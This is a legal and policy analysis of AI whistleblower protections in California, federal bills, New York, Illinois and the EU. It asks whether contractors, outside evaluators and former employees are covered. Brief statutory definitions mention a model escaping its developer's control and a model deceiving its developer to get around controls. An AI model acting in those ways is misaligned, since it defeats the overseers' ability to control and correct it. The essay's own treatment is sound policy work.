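# Whether AI whistleblower protections should cover contractors, evaluators and former employees

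## Who is protected today when they report a danger at an AI company?

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger at an organisation they work for. Most do so by forbidding retaliation, which is punishing someone for a disclosure, for example by dismissal, blacklisting, a lawsuit or the loss of company shares. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason or none, so a worker dismissed after reporting a problem has no claim unless a law makes that particular punishment illegal. An anti-retaliation law rarely prevents the dismissal, but it lets the worker go to an agency or a court afterwards and ask for the job back, lost pay or damages.

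Laws protecting whistleblowers at AI companies are new. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements. They also thought ordinary whistleblower laws would help little, because those laws protect reports of lawbreaking and the risks they feared did not yet break any law. California responded in September 2025 with SB 53, the first of the state laws discussed here. Congress has proposals before it but has not passed a statute.

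Whether a law protects a whistleblower depends on who makes the report, what it is about, and who receives it. Lawyers call the rule about who may report the law's personal scope. A report that meets all three requirements is a protected disclosure. If it fails one, the company may punish the person without breaking that law, even if the warning was accurate and important.

Suppose a large AI developer in California tests a new model before release and finds that it gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon, then publishes a report stating that its tests found no such ability. Four people know the report is false: a staff engineer who ran the tests; a red-teamer, who attacks models to expose harmful behaviour and sells that service to the company under a contract; an evaluator whose nonprofit employer examined the model under an unpaid agreement with the developer; and an engineer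 who worked on the tests and left the company a month ago. If all four sent the same letter to California's Attorney General, they would not have the same protection.

### California's two tiers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 and 1107.1 of California's Labor Code and add to section 1102.5, an older law that covers employees in every industry.

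Section 1102.5 lets any employee report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, either to a government or law enforcement agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53 made this older right much more useful by turning several safety failures into violations. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI, the main ones are misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failure to report a critical safety incident, and failure to follow the company's own framework. Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, expressly preserves the right for "employees who are not covered employees". The false report in the example is a violation, so the staff engineer could safely report it even if her job had nothing to do with safety.

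Suppose the company publishes the true result but releases the model anyway, and nothing in its framework forbids this. There may then be a danger to report but no violation. In that case SB 53 protects a smaller group, the covered employees, whom section 1107 defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes an engineer who runs weapons tests, but not a colleague in billing who happened to see the results. It is less clear who is covered between those two cases. LawAI points out that a broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security, since theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow one might include only the team that works on catastrophic risk. A court may have to choose between these readings. Until one does, an employee whose coverage is unclear cannot know before giving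 a warning whether the law protects it.

The danger also has to be of the right kind and size. As FindLaw prints the definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
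- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a person directs with the model's help falls outside the list at any scale, as LawAI notes.

California's SB 53 protects warnings of danger before harm occurs, but only from covered employees and only about very large harms on a short list. Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities "pose" a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a kind of foreseeable risk. Some press accounts have claimed that warnings are unprotected until harm has occurred, perhaps through confusion with a related term, "critical safety incident". Most kinds of critical safety incident do require harm that has already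 happened, such as death, injury or lost property. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, where a material increase in risk is enough. LawAI correctly notes that SB 53 does not protect a warning about the risk of a critical safety incident as such. If a security engineer warns that thieves could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the warning is protected only if the theft would create a catastrophic risk or if the weak security breaks SB 53 or another law.

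Covered employees have fewer choices of whom to tell about a danger than about a violation. They may report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The list excludes journalists and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports an honest but thinly supported concern, and whose identity is then revealed, has no claim under section 1107.1 despite having used the channel properly.

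The law favours employees who do have a claim. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way regardless. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe it occurred, and can award lawyers' fees. SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making these disclosures. State fines are at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

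The red-teamer and the evaluator cannot use any of these protections against the developer. Both sections refer to employees, and legislators removed contractors from SB 53 before passing it. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is an employee, but relying on that argument would be a big risk. Neither definition mentions former staff, such as the engineer who left.

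### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect a much wider group. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in the US Senate as S. 1792, with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect every "covered individual", a term that includes current and former employees and independent contractors. Their duties and the size of the company or its models do not matter, so a red-teamer would qualify as well as a staff engineer.

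The bill probably would not cover the evaluator. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. The nonprofit, not the developer, pays her, so the developer would not count as her employer if it retaliated against her.

Information qualifies if it concerns a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or an "AI violation". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Breaches of state law do not count. In the example, the false report breaks SB 53 but perhaps no federal statute, in which case the red-teamer would have to rely on a failure to respond appropriately to such a danger.

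The "substantial and specific danger" standard is considerably easier to meet than California's because it has no casualty threshold or list of qualifying catastrophes. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, gives the example of an employee who warns that a chatbot fosters emotional dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes. This would hardly count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it could well be a substantial and specific danger to public health. The phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal civil servants, and courts have had decades to interpret it.

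The bill's requirement that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger is new. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for two organisations that support the bill. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, that no court has settled what an appropriate response is, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The first worry looks overstated. The bill protects information about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate should be enough, even if it later proves wrong. The other two worries are valid. If an engineer's warning led the company to set up a committee, any lawyer would have trouble telling her whether the bill would protect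 her if she then went to a regulator.

Reports could go to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the employer with authority to act. The list again leaves out the press. A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court, before a jury, if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. Someone who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an agreement to arbitrate could not block the claim.

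None of this is law. The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 15 May 2025, the day it was introduced. In July 2026, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, still listed it there, with no hearings or other activity. The House companion bill is H.R. 3460.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried a faster route in June 2026 by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their amendment, SA 6115, as "ordered to lie on the table", the Senate's usual wording for an amendment that a senator has filed and may call up later. SA 6115 was one of more than 370 amendments listed that day, and its entry records no vote.

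Sayidali and colleagues write in their commentary that the defence bill version improves on the original by extending protection to contractors. That is wrong if the original is S. 1792, which already names independent contractors in its definition of a covered individual. A month earlier, Gitau and colleagues, a group that includes all three commentary authors, had credited S. 1792 with protecting contractors. The amendment therefore gives contractor protections a second chance to become law but does not widen them.

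### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a second federal proposal, a discussion draft of a much larger law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) called it a major step on a difficult path. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

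Section 113 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) takes its definitions of "covered individual" and "employer" almost word for word from S. 1792, so it covers the same three people in the example and leaves out the same one. What they could report is less certain. The draft defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law and omits both dangers and the separate category for security lapses. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal civil service statute, one of which contains the substantial and specific danger standard.

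If that cross-reference works, the draft protects warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct, regardless of how the company responded. It may not work, because Congress wrote those paragraphs for government employees, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law. A worker would be unwise to rely on the cross-reference before a court rules on it or the sponsors redraft it.

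### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act imposes safety duties on frontier developers from 1 January 2027. The state relies on section 740 of its Labor Law, which applies to all industries, to protect whistleblowers. Since a 2021 reform, the section has counted former employees and individual independent contractors as employees. It protects reports of lawbreaking and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. As written, New York's law protects contract red-teamers better than California's does.

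Illinois followed California's model more closely. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the state's SB 315 was signed in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group. The House draft requires neither.

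The European Union defines the protected group most broadly. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers, former workers, and people who work under the direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of that Act. An evaluator at a nonprofit would have a good argument that she is protected, though if the nonprofit's agreement with the AI company is unpaid, there might be room to dispute whether it is a contractor or supplier. However, the Directive only protects reports of breaches, so it doesn't cover a report of a danger that infringes no EU rule.

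| Law or bill | Independent contractors | Outside evaluators' staff | Former staff | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Labor Code 1107.1 (in force) | No | No | Not mentioned | Catastrophic risks only, from covered employees |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 (in force) | No | Not against the developer | Only against a later employer that punishes an earlier report | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 (in force) | Yes, if individuals | Not against the developer, unless they also work for it | Yes | Yes |
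| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792 (proposed) | Yes | Not if the developer does not pay them | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Great American AI Act draft, section 113 (proposed) | Yes | Not if the developer does not pay them | Yes | Unclear |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with AI Act Article 87 (in force) | Yes | Yes, if they work for a contractor, subcontractor or supplier | Yes | No |

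The House draft could also weaken the California protections. Its section 121 would stop states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, would survive because laws of general application are exempt. But an employee who uses it needs a violation to report, and many of the violations most relevant to AI safety are breaches of SB 53, so section 1102.5 could become less useful to the staff engineer.

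## Should independent contractors be covered?

SB 53 protected contractors for most of the time it was a bill, but legislators removed them in the last weeks before it passed. As a result, a red-teamer who contracts directly with a developer and knows that its weapons report is false cannot report it as safely as a staff engineer can. Her legal position also differs from that of someone on the staff of a firm that the developer hires.

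AI developers give contractors some of the work most likely to uncover a danger. According to LawAI, they frequently use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and also hire them for long engagements and management roles. Their number is unclear. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, wrote in December 2025 that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, but it gave no figures. Any industry total would mix red-teamers with data labellers and office cleaners, so contractors' access is a better argument for coverage than their number. A contractor who spends weeks trying to get weapons advice out of an unreleased model may know more about what it can do than most of the company's own staff.

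### How California covered contractors and then removed them

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which both houses passed in late August 2024 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The Public Press reports that the bill would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

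Newsom then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended protecting contractors and third parties along with all employees. "Recommended" may be too strong a word. When the experts discussed which concerns the law should protect, they wrote only that policymakers "may consider" going further, and their advice on contractors may have been just as tentative.

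Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had meanwhile introduced SB 53. An early version covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope that the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* called "close to ideal". The bill drew little resistance at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, notes that no opposition had arrived in time.

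In July, SB 53's whistleblower protections still covered contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The July text also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside organisations that worked on catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September text, still describes protections for "employees and contractors". The Legislature's analysis of the 5 September text lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among thirteen recent changes.

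The changes were large enough to send the bill back to committee on 11 September. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that the chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated in its new analysis that the changes would leave red-teamers and auditors without protection. It said that the amendments as a group addressed "opposition concerns".

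It is hard to tell who objected to covering contractors in particular. The September analysis quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. They complained that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry" and that existing law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, was clearer. The quoted passages do not mention contractors, but the groups were commenting on the 5 September text, which no longer covered contractors. In a letter quoted in the analysis of the 2 September text, another trade group, Chamber of Progress, warned of "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". The quoted part of that letter does not mention contractors either.

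When the Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson later declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office. The record therefore supports the claim that industry pressed for weaker whistleblower provisions, but it does not show who asked legislators to remove contractors from coverage.

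### The case for a narrower law

The fullest public defence of the narrowing came from Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that co-sponsored SB 53. He told the San Francisco Public Press that companies feared for their trade secrets and did not want whistleblowers to drag them "in public or in private". He also argued that the more people a law covers, the more will use it unfairly against companies.

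The worry about trade secrets is reasonable. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because a company keeps it secret, such as a training method or a model's weights. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one person who knew them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. Contractors may add to the risk, since a freelance red-teamer can work for several competing developers in the same year.

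A law can protect contractors without protecting everything they might disclose. The Institute suggests limiting protection to reports made to a designated government office that can handle them securely. SB 53 already comes close to this with its short list of permitted recipients. A contractor who gave model weights to a competitor or test results to a newspaper would have had no protection under that list. Limiting who can receive reports also resolves most of the concern about publicity.

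Information can still leak from a government office. SB 53 reduces that risk by exempting whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from the state's public records law. The Attorney General must also give strong consideration to trade secrets before passing a report on, and must leave trade secrets out of the annual summary. LawAI notes that the law does not impose a general duty of confidentiality on this channel. That gap is worth closing, but it affects employees' reports as much as contractors', so it is a poor reason to exclude only contractors.

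Gandhi's argument about numbers is harder to answer. Contracts end often, and a developer that lets fifty lapse in a year makes fifty decisions that a contractor could call retaliation. SB 53's burden of proof, which favours whistleblowers, would make those decisions harder to defend. But the contractor would still have to show that she had reasonable cause for her report and that the report was linked to the decision. Someone who invented a safety concern in the last week of a contract would struggle to show either.

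Gandhi offered no figures for how many unfair claims to expect. New York's whistleblower law already covers individual contractors, so the state's courts would be a good place to look for a surge in such claims. Legislators could also adapt the remedy to contract work. Reinstatement makes little sense when a contract had two weeks left, but a court could award pay for those weeks and for any renewal the company would otherwise have offered.

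Another argument for protecting only a small group is that its members' reports should be better informed. LawAI counts this as an advantage of SB 53, since the employees responsible for the most serious risks are probably the best placed to assess them. This is a good reason to select people by the work they do rather than by the kind of contract they signed. A contractor who tests models for weapons capabilities knows more about those capabilities than an employee who sells subscriptions. If expertise is the aim, SB 53 could keep its test of job duties and apply it to contractors too.

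Several groups that had backed the bill disliked the final version. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower scope was "concerning" and that the broadest scope best protects whistleblowers and the public. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, objected that legislators had limited protection to people in certain parts of a company who report certain kinds of threat. Her objection is about employees at least as much as contractors.

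In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed both organisations as supporters, but it warned that some advocates might not have had time to react to the amendments. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, names contractors, consultants and external auditors among the "highly qualified whistleblowers" whom the law leaves out.

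### What the Defend Trade Secrets Act already allows

Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. Companies are supposed to mention it in any confidentiality agreement with a contractor or consultant, and a company that leaves it out loses the right to some damages if it later sues that person.

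This weakens the trade-secret objection considerably. In the example, the company's false report breaks SB 53, so the red-teamer can describe the hidden test results in a confidential letter to California's Attorney General without being liable under trade secret law. Excluding her from SB 53's whistleblower protections therefore doesn't keep the secret from the state, and only leaves the company free to end her contract for sending the letter.

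The immunity has four important limits:

- **It requires a suspected violation.** If the company published the true result and lawfully released the model anyway, the red-teamer would have a danger to report but no immunity for the secrets in her letter.
- **It requires confidentiality.** A post on social media or a call to a journalist falls outside it.
- **It applies to trade secret law.** The company might still sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and she would then have to persuade a court not to enforce the agreement.
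- **It does not forbid retaliation.** The company could end her contract or warn other developers not to hire her without breaking the Act.

A law that protected contractors who report dangers that break no law would need its own immunity for confidential reports. Otherwise, a company could not punish a red-teamer by cancelling her contract but might still be able to sue her over what she disclosed.

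### Contractors in transport safety laws

Supporters of wider coverage often point to other dangerous industries. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and rail, and reported that those laws protect "any employee or contractor". But the aviation and rail statutes protect individual contractors less than that phrase suggests.

The aviation law, section 42121 of title 49 of the US Code, forbids airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors to retaliate against "an employee". The Federal Railroad Safety Act likewise protects employees from retaliation by railway companies and their contractors. In both laws, "contractor" means another business that must not retaliate. A mechanic employed by a maintenance company is clearly protected, but a self-employed inspector who bills the airline directly would have to argue that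 she counts as an employee.

Trucking law offers a closer precedent for the red-teamer. The Surface Transportation Assistance Act defines an employee to include an independent contractor who is personally driving a commercial vehicle. The definition reflects the fact that a driver with bad brakes endangers other people whether or not he is on the payroll. The same reasoning supports covering a contractor who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, but it gives less support to covering every supplier of an AI company.

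### When a contractor is legally an employee

Some people whom AI companies call contractors may already be protected, because a label in a contract does not decide who is an employee in California. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 5* (2019) explains that the state Supreme Court's 2018 *Dynamex* decision created a presumption that a worker is an employee for claims under the state's wage orders. The bill extended this rule, known as the ABC test, to the whole Labor Code, including both relevant whistleblower sections.

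The test is now in section 2775, which the law firm Littler reproduces in Littler's *AB 2257 in "Legislative Format"* (2020). It starts from the presumption that anyone who provides "labor or services for remuneration" is an employee. The company can defeat the presumption only by proving all three of these conditions:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in practice
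- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind

The developer pays the red-teamer, so the presumption applies to her. It would not apply to an unpaid adviser, whom the early text of SB 53 covered. The company can probably prove condition A if she chooses her own methods and hours and delivers a report at the end, but probably not if a manager tells her each morning which attacks to try and reviews her work as he would an employee's.

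Condition B is probably the hardest for the company to meet. In *Dynamex*, the court contrasted a plumber who fixes a leak in a shop with a seamstress who sews dresses at home for a clothing manufacturer. The plumber's work is outside the shop's usual business, while the seamstress's work is part of the manufacturer's. The red-teamer looks more like the seamstress, because the company tests every major model before release, its own engineers do the same work, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The company could argue that its business is building and selling models and that testing them is a separate specialism.

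To meet condition C, the company would need to show that the red-teamer has a real business of her own, with evidence such as other clients, advertising or a registered company. Someone who left a staff job to do the same work for one developer would probably not meet this condition. The company must prove all three conditions, so if it can't prove B, the red-teamer is an employee even if she has a dozen other clients.

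The red-teamer could still lose through an exemption. California exempts certain professional services from the ABC test. Vote Smart's *Establishes Criteria For Determining Who Is An Employee*, a summary of the 2019 bill, lists marketing, graphic design and grant writing among them, but AI red-teaming does not fit those categories. The exemption for contracts between two genuine businesses is a more serious obstacle, because it can cover a sole trader who sets her own rates and hours, works for other clients and meets a list of further conditions. If it applied, a court would use an older test from a 1989 case, *Borello*, which weighs many factors and gives most weight to the company's right to control the work, so her claim would be weaker the more independent her business was.

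Section 2775 requires neither full-time work nor a long contract, so it could help more people than the long-term, full-time contractors LawAI had in mind. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, from Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that represents employers, refers to the state's "expansive definitions" of an employee and suggests that AI developers review their agreements with contractors.

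A company would answer that legislators deliberately removed contractors from SB 53, and it could quote the Assembly committee's statement that red-teamers have no protection. The red-teamer could reply that the amendment excluded only genuine contractors, as determined by the ABC test. Her reading of the statute seems better, but she could not be confident that a judge would agree. Even if the judge did, she would have only an employee's rights. To be protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, she would still have to show that her duties made her a covered employee.

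This is weak protection even if the red-teamer would eventually win. She must decide whether to write to the Attorney General before any court has ruled on her status, and that ruling may depend on how the company supervises other contractors, which she may not know. The company might also spend far more fighting her than her own claim is worth, because a ruling that she is an employee could expose it to claims for wages and payroll taxes from everyone who works on similar terms. An ordinary employee does not face this dispute over status. The red-teamer would have avoided it too under the 2 September text of SB 53, which would have protected her whether she was an employee or a contractor.

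## Should outside evaluators and other companies' staff be covered?

Unlike the contract red-teamer, whom the developer pays directly, the evaluator deals with the developer only through her nonprofit employer's unpaid testing agreement. If she tells the Attorney General that the weapons report is false, both organisations can punish her. The nonprofit can dismiss her, perhaps to stay on good terms with the developer. The developer can cut off the nonprofit's access, let the agreement lapse, or ask the nonprofit to take her off the project.

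California law covers only the dismissal. Section 1102.5 would stop the nonprofit from firing her for reporting a violation, but it does not restrain the developer. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even for taking part in a government investigation. If the Attorney General received the staff engineer's letter and phoned the evaluator to check it, the developer could end the nonprofit's access because she answered.

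### How the federal bill treats the evaluator

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act forbids an "employer" to punish a "covered individual" for certain reports. Whether that helps the evaluator depends on four points:

1. **She is probably a covered individual.** The definition includes "an employee" without specifying whose.
2. **The nonprofit is her employer.** It pays her for her work, so the bill would forbid it to dismiss her for a qualifying report to a regulator. The violation she reports need not be the nonprofit's own.
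3. **The developer is probably not her employer.** The bill's definition turns on paying "a covered individual" for work, and the developer pays her nothing.
4. **Losing access is probably not a forbidden punishment.** The bill bars discrimination in the "terms and conditions" of a person's employment or contract work. If the developer shuts the nonprofit out, her job and salary may stay exactly as they were.

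Her lawyer could contest the third point. The developer is an employer in general, because it pays its own engineers, who are covered individuals. The bill forbids an employer to retaliate "directly or indirectly" against "a covered individual", which might apply to a developer that pressed the nonprofit to fire her. The argument would not help her if the developer only ended access, because the fourth point would still defeat her claim.

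A fee from the developer would not bring the nonprofit's evaluators under the definition either, because the money would go to the nonprofit and the definition requires pay to an individual. Staff at a commercial auditing firm with a large contract would therefore fall outside the definition too, like the unpaid evaluator.

The bill's reporting channels also suit her poorly. An evaluator who thinks a developer has misreported a result would normally tell the developer's safety team first. But the bill protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor or someone else working for the same employer, which for her is the nonprofit. If she emailed the developer's head of safety and the nonprofit fired her for upsetting a partner, she might have no claim.

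### Agency workers and unpaid researchers

An agency worker may sit beside the developer's own staff and take orders from the same manager, while a staffing agency pays her wages. Under the federal bill, she would have to argue that the developer pays her through the agency. California law is more promising for her. Greenberg Traurig alerts developers to joint-employer liability, the rule that two businesses can both be a worker's employer, usually because both control the worker's pay, hours or working conditions. California's whistleblower laws could therefore bind a developer that sets an agency red-teamer's daily tasks. The nonprofit evaluator can hardly use this argument, since the value of her work depends on the developer not controlling it.

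Other testers do not do this work for an employer. Sayidali and colleagues point to unpaid academics and invited red-teamers, whose access a company can end by suspending an account, and to independent researchers, whom it might also sue. They call leaving such people out a step backwards, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, has rewarded outside informants for years. But a reward paid after a successful case does not stop a developer from closing a researcher's account when the case begins.

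### The "covered person" amendment

In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues proposed a way to bring evaluators into the federal bill. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people raising concerns at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group. Their proposal has three parts:

- **A "covered person" instead of a "covered individual".** The term would include organisations, and anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement.
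- **A wider "employer".** It would include any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer through a written contract, whether or not it pays.
- **A direct right to sue.** A covered person could go straight to a federal court where a complaint to the Secretary of Labor would not be appropriate.

This would largely solve the evaluator's problem with pay, because the developer granted access under a written agreement and can influence her work through it. Including organisations also matters, because the nonprofit would be the one to lose access and could sue in its own name.

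Besides adopting new definitions, Congress would need to list ending an evaluator's access and refusing to renew it among the forbidden punishments, since neither is obviously a term of employment. The proposed definition of "employer" is also loose. A foundation that funds the tests can influence the evaluator's work through a written contract, the grant agreement, so it might count as her employer too.

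The Institute for Law & AI gives the best reason for covering testers. It treats whistleblower law as a cheap way for government to gather information, so coverage should depend on who is likely to have that information. Independent testers, including volunteers, are well placed to notice new risks, and the Institute wants them to be able to report those risks to government securely and confidentially. By that reasoning, whether someone is paid is a poor test of whether they should be covered. The evaluator knows as much about the hidden weapons result as the staff engineer does. The argument does not support a general right for testers to publish what they have seen.

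### What Lawson v. FMR decided

Gitau and colleagues call the evaluator's situation "directly analogous" to *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, a 2014 US Supreme Court case. The comparison works only for retaliation by the evaluator's own employer.

Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed and advised Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds counted as public companies but, as is normal in that industry, had no employees. Lawson raised concerns that the funds' expenses were overstated, and later resigned after what she described as retaliation. Zang was dismissed after raising concerns about errors in a draft filing to the SEC. They sued their employers under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an anti-fraud law that Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Section 806 bars public companies and their contractors from punishing "an employee" for reporting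 fraud. The employers argued that "an employee" meant only an employee of the public company.

The Court ruled for Lawson and Zang by six votes to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, read the sentence in its ordinary sense, as barring a contractor from retaliating against its own employee. Any other reading would have protected almost nobody in the mutual fund industry. Ginsburg also noted that Congress had wanted to encourage outside accountants and lawyers like Enron's to speak up.

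Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent found the text ambiguous and relied partly on the section's headings, which refer to employees of publicly traded companies. Since section 806 also binds those companies' officers and employees, Sotomayor warned that the majority's reading could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company. The majority replied that the case was a mainstream one and that it did not need to define the law's outer limits.

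In *Lawson*, the whistleblowers were suing their own employers. The evaluator's equivalent claim would be against the nonprofit, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would already allow it. *Lawson* did not decide whether a client may punish a contractor's staff. Ginsburg's reading may even hurt the evaluator, because a court that assumes "an employee" means the retaliator's own employee could easily read "a covered individual" the same way. That would defeat the argument that the developer is an employer because it pays other people.

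The history of section 806 better supports changing the bill. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010. Senator Grassley, who helped write section 806, was among those who had objected to the dismissals. A pay-based definition in his AI bill could lead to the same kind of dispute about which company counts.

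### Federal contractors' staff

Gitau and colleagues' other main precedent is section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, which dates from 2013. It protects employees of companies and nonprofits that receive federal contracts or grants when they report gross waste, breaches of law connected with the contract or grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The person reporting does not have to work for the government, although the report usually concerns the government's money or programme.

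Here too, the claim is mainly against the person's own employer. Section 4712 generally bars a contractor from retaliating even when an official of its government client asked it to. The exception is an order that the official has authority to give and the contractor has no discretion to refuse.

A Senate bill, S. 4631, would close that exception. Under the text that Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Senate record, no official would have authority to request a reprisal, and agencies could propose discipline for any official who requests one. The bill would also protect contractors and grantees themselves, including organisations, along with their staff. These two changes are the nearest federal model for dealing with a developer that pressures a nonprofit to silence an evaluator. An AI law could copy them by forbidding a developer to request a reprisal and letting the nonprofit bring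 a claim.

S. 4631 would seldom help the evaluator, because it applies to organisations that work for the government or receive its grants. If her nonprofit had a federal grant, the bill might protect her from retaliation by the nonprofit, but it would not require a developer to continue a private testing agreement.

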